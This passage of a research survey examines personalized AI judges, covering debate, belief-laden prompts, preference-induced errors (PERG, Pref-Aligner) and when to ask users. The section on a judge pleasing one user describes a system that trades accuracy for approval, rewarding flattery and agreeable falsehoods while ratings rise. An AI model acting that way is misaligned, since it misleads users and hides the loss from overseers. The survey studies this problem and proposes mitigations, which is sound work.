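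Since these questions have no correct answer, the study could not measure the judge's accuracy. It also did not test whether the verdict suited any particular user. Testing this would require people to bring their own questions, read the debate and say which side they agree with afterward. A model judge could then predict their answers with and without seeing the debate. Without such a test, there is no evidence that debate helps a judge decide for an individual.

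### When a judge learns to please one user

A judge that fits its verdicts closely to one user runs the opposite risk of rewarding flattery or falsehood. The best-of-16 table shows how this can happen even when the judge represents the user's taste correctly. As m rises from 0 to 1, Ana becomes more satisfied, but the average quality of the answers she receives falls from 1.77 to 1.25. If S is how far an answer agrees with what Ana already believes, and Q is how accurate it is, a system that optimizes for her approval will sacrifice accuracy for it. User ratings would not reveal the problem because they would go up.

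The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues show that beliefs in a judge's prompt can override its knowledge. When the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief about a technology, it chose the correct statement 91% of the time before a debate and 93% after. When the belief was false, debate reduced its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Other models did somewhat better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% before the debate to 20% after.

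The personas used by Rahman and colleagues raised accuracy even though they also included mistaken beliefs. This is probably because the false beliefs in the later study were chosen to point directly to the false answer, whereas a persona's general skepticism about vaccines doesn't settle a specific claim about masks. A profile is therefore most dangerous when it states an opinion on the question the judge has to decide.

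Even harmless user preferences can introduce errors when a model writes an answer. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), Okite, Deng and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with known answers, first alone and then with a user preference, such as a liking for concise replies. Their test, PERG, measures the breakage rate, the share of questions a model answered correctly without the preference but wrongly with it. The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for the small model Mistral-7B.

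These figures probably overstate the damage. The breakage rate doesn't count questions that a model got wrong at first and right with the preference, and some answers might have changed on a second try even without the preference. But the individual errors suggest that preferences do cause some of the mistakes. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, a preference for brevity could make a model skip some of them. On short factual questions, requests for clarity and brevity did the least harm, and requests for context or practical examples did more. Models that reason at length before they answer may be less affected, since Ben's wish for a two-sentence answer need not shorten the reasoning.

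PERG tests models that write answers, not models that judge them. A judge told that a user likes brevity might prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one, but the study doesn't measure how often that happens. Researchers could easily measure it by pairing a correct answer that ignores a user's preference with a wrong one that follows it, and counting how often a personalized judge picks the wrong one.

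### Shared standards for facts, personal standards for the rest

One response is to keep a single standard for facts and safety and let users decide the rest, as Gârbacea proposes with bounded personalization. Okite and colleagues tested a similar split for writing answers. In their method, Pref-Aligner, one model answers the question without seeing the user's preferences, and a second model then adapts the answer to them. Among questions the model could answer correctly without a preference, the share of final answers that were wrong or ignored the preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama-3-70B, from 20.9% to 18.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral-8x7B. Errors remain partly because the second model can still introduce a mistake when it rewrites the answer.

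A judge could first reject answers with factual errors or dangerous advice, without seeing what the user likes or believes, and then rank the remaining answers by the user's criteria. Developers could test the first step on questions with known answers, and could use critics or debate to improve it. The second step would need labels from the users themselves. Separating the steps would stop the judge from favoring a false answer because the user would like it, if the first step is strict enough.

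The two steps are not always easy to separate. Suppose the short necklace answer recommends white gold and leaves out that some white gold contains nickel, to which some people are allergic. Every sentence in it is true, and for most users the omission only makes the answer shorter, but it could harm a user with a nickel allergy. The first step should therefore use facts such as Ana's allergies and budget, but not her opinions about gold. People also disagree about what counts as unsafe, so a developer who sets a shared standard is still choosing for users who would have chosen differently.

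In the remaining cases, asking the person is often better than guessing. In the best-of-16 illustration, suppose a judge assigns probability p to Ben preferring short answers. The expected value of an answer to him is Q − (2p − 1) × S, so the judge should give style a weight of 2p − 1. Ben's average gain is 1.77 × √(1 + (2p − 1)²).

| How sure the judge is of Ben's taste, p | Best weight on short style | Ben's average gain |
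|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.77 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.84 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.26 |
| 100%, because he said so | 1 | 2.50 |

A guess that is right 65% of the time adds very little, about a tenth of what one clear answer from Ben would add. If the judge treated the guess as certain and used the full weight, Ben's average gain would be 1.62, which is worse than if it ignored style.

Asking has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Questions take time, and users may describe their wishes in words as vague as "helpful". A system should ask only when the answer would change its choice. Reward models that predict disagreement could help identify those cases. A judge's stated certainty could also help, although developers would have to set the threshold separately for each model. They would also have to correct the penalty for clarifying questions that Zhang and colleagues found. They could do this by having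 the judge score the whole exchange, including the model's answer after Ben replies.
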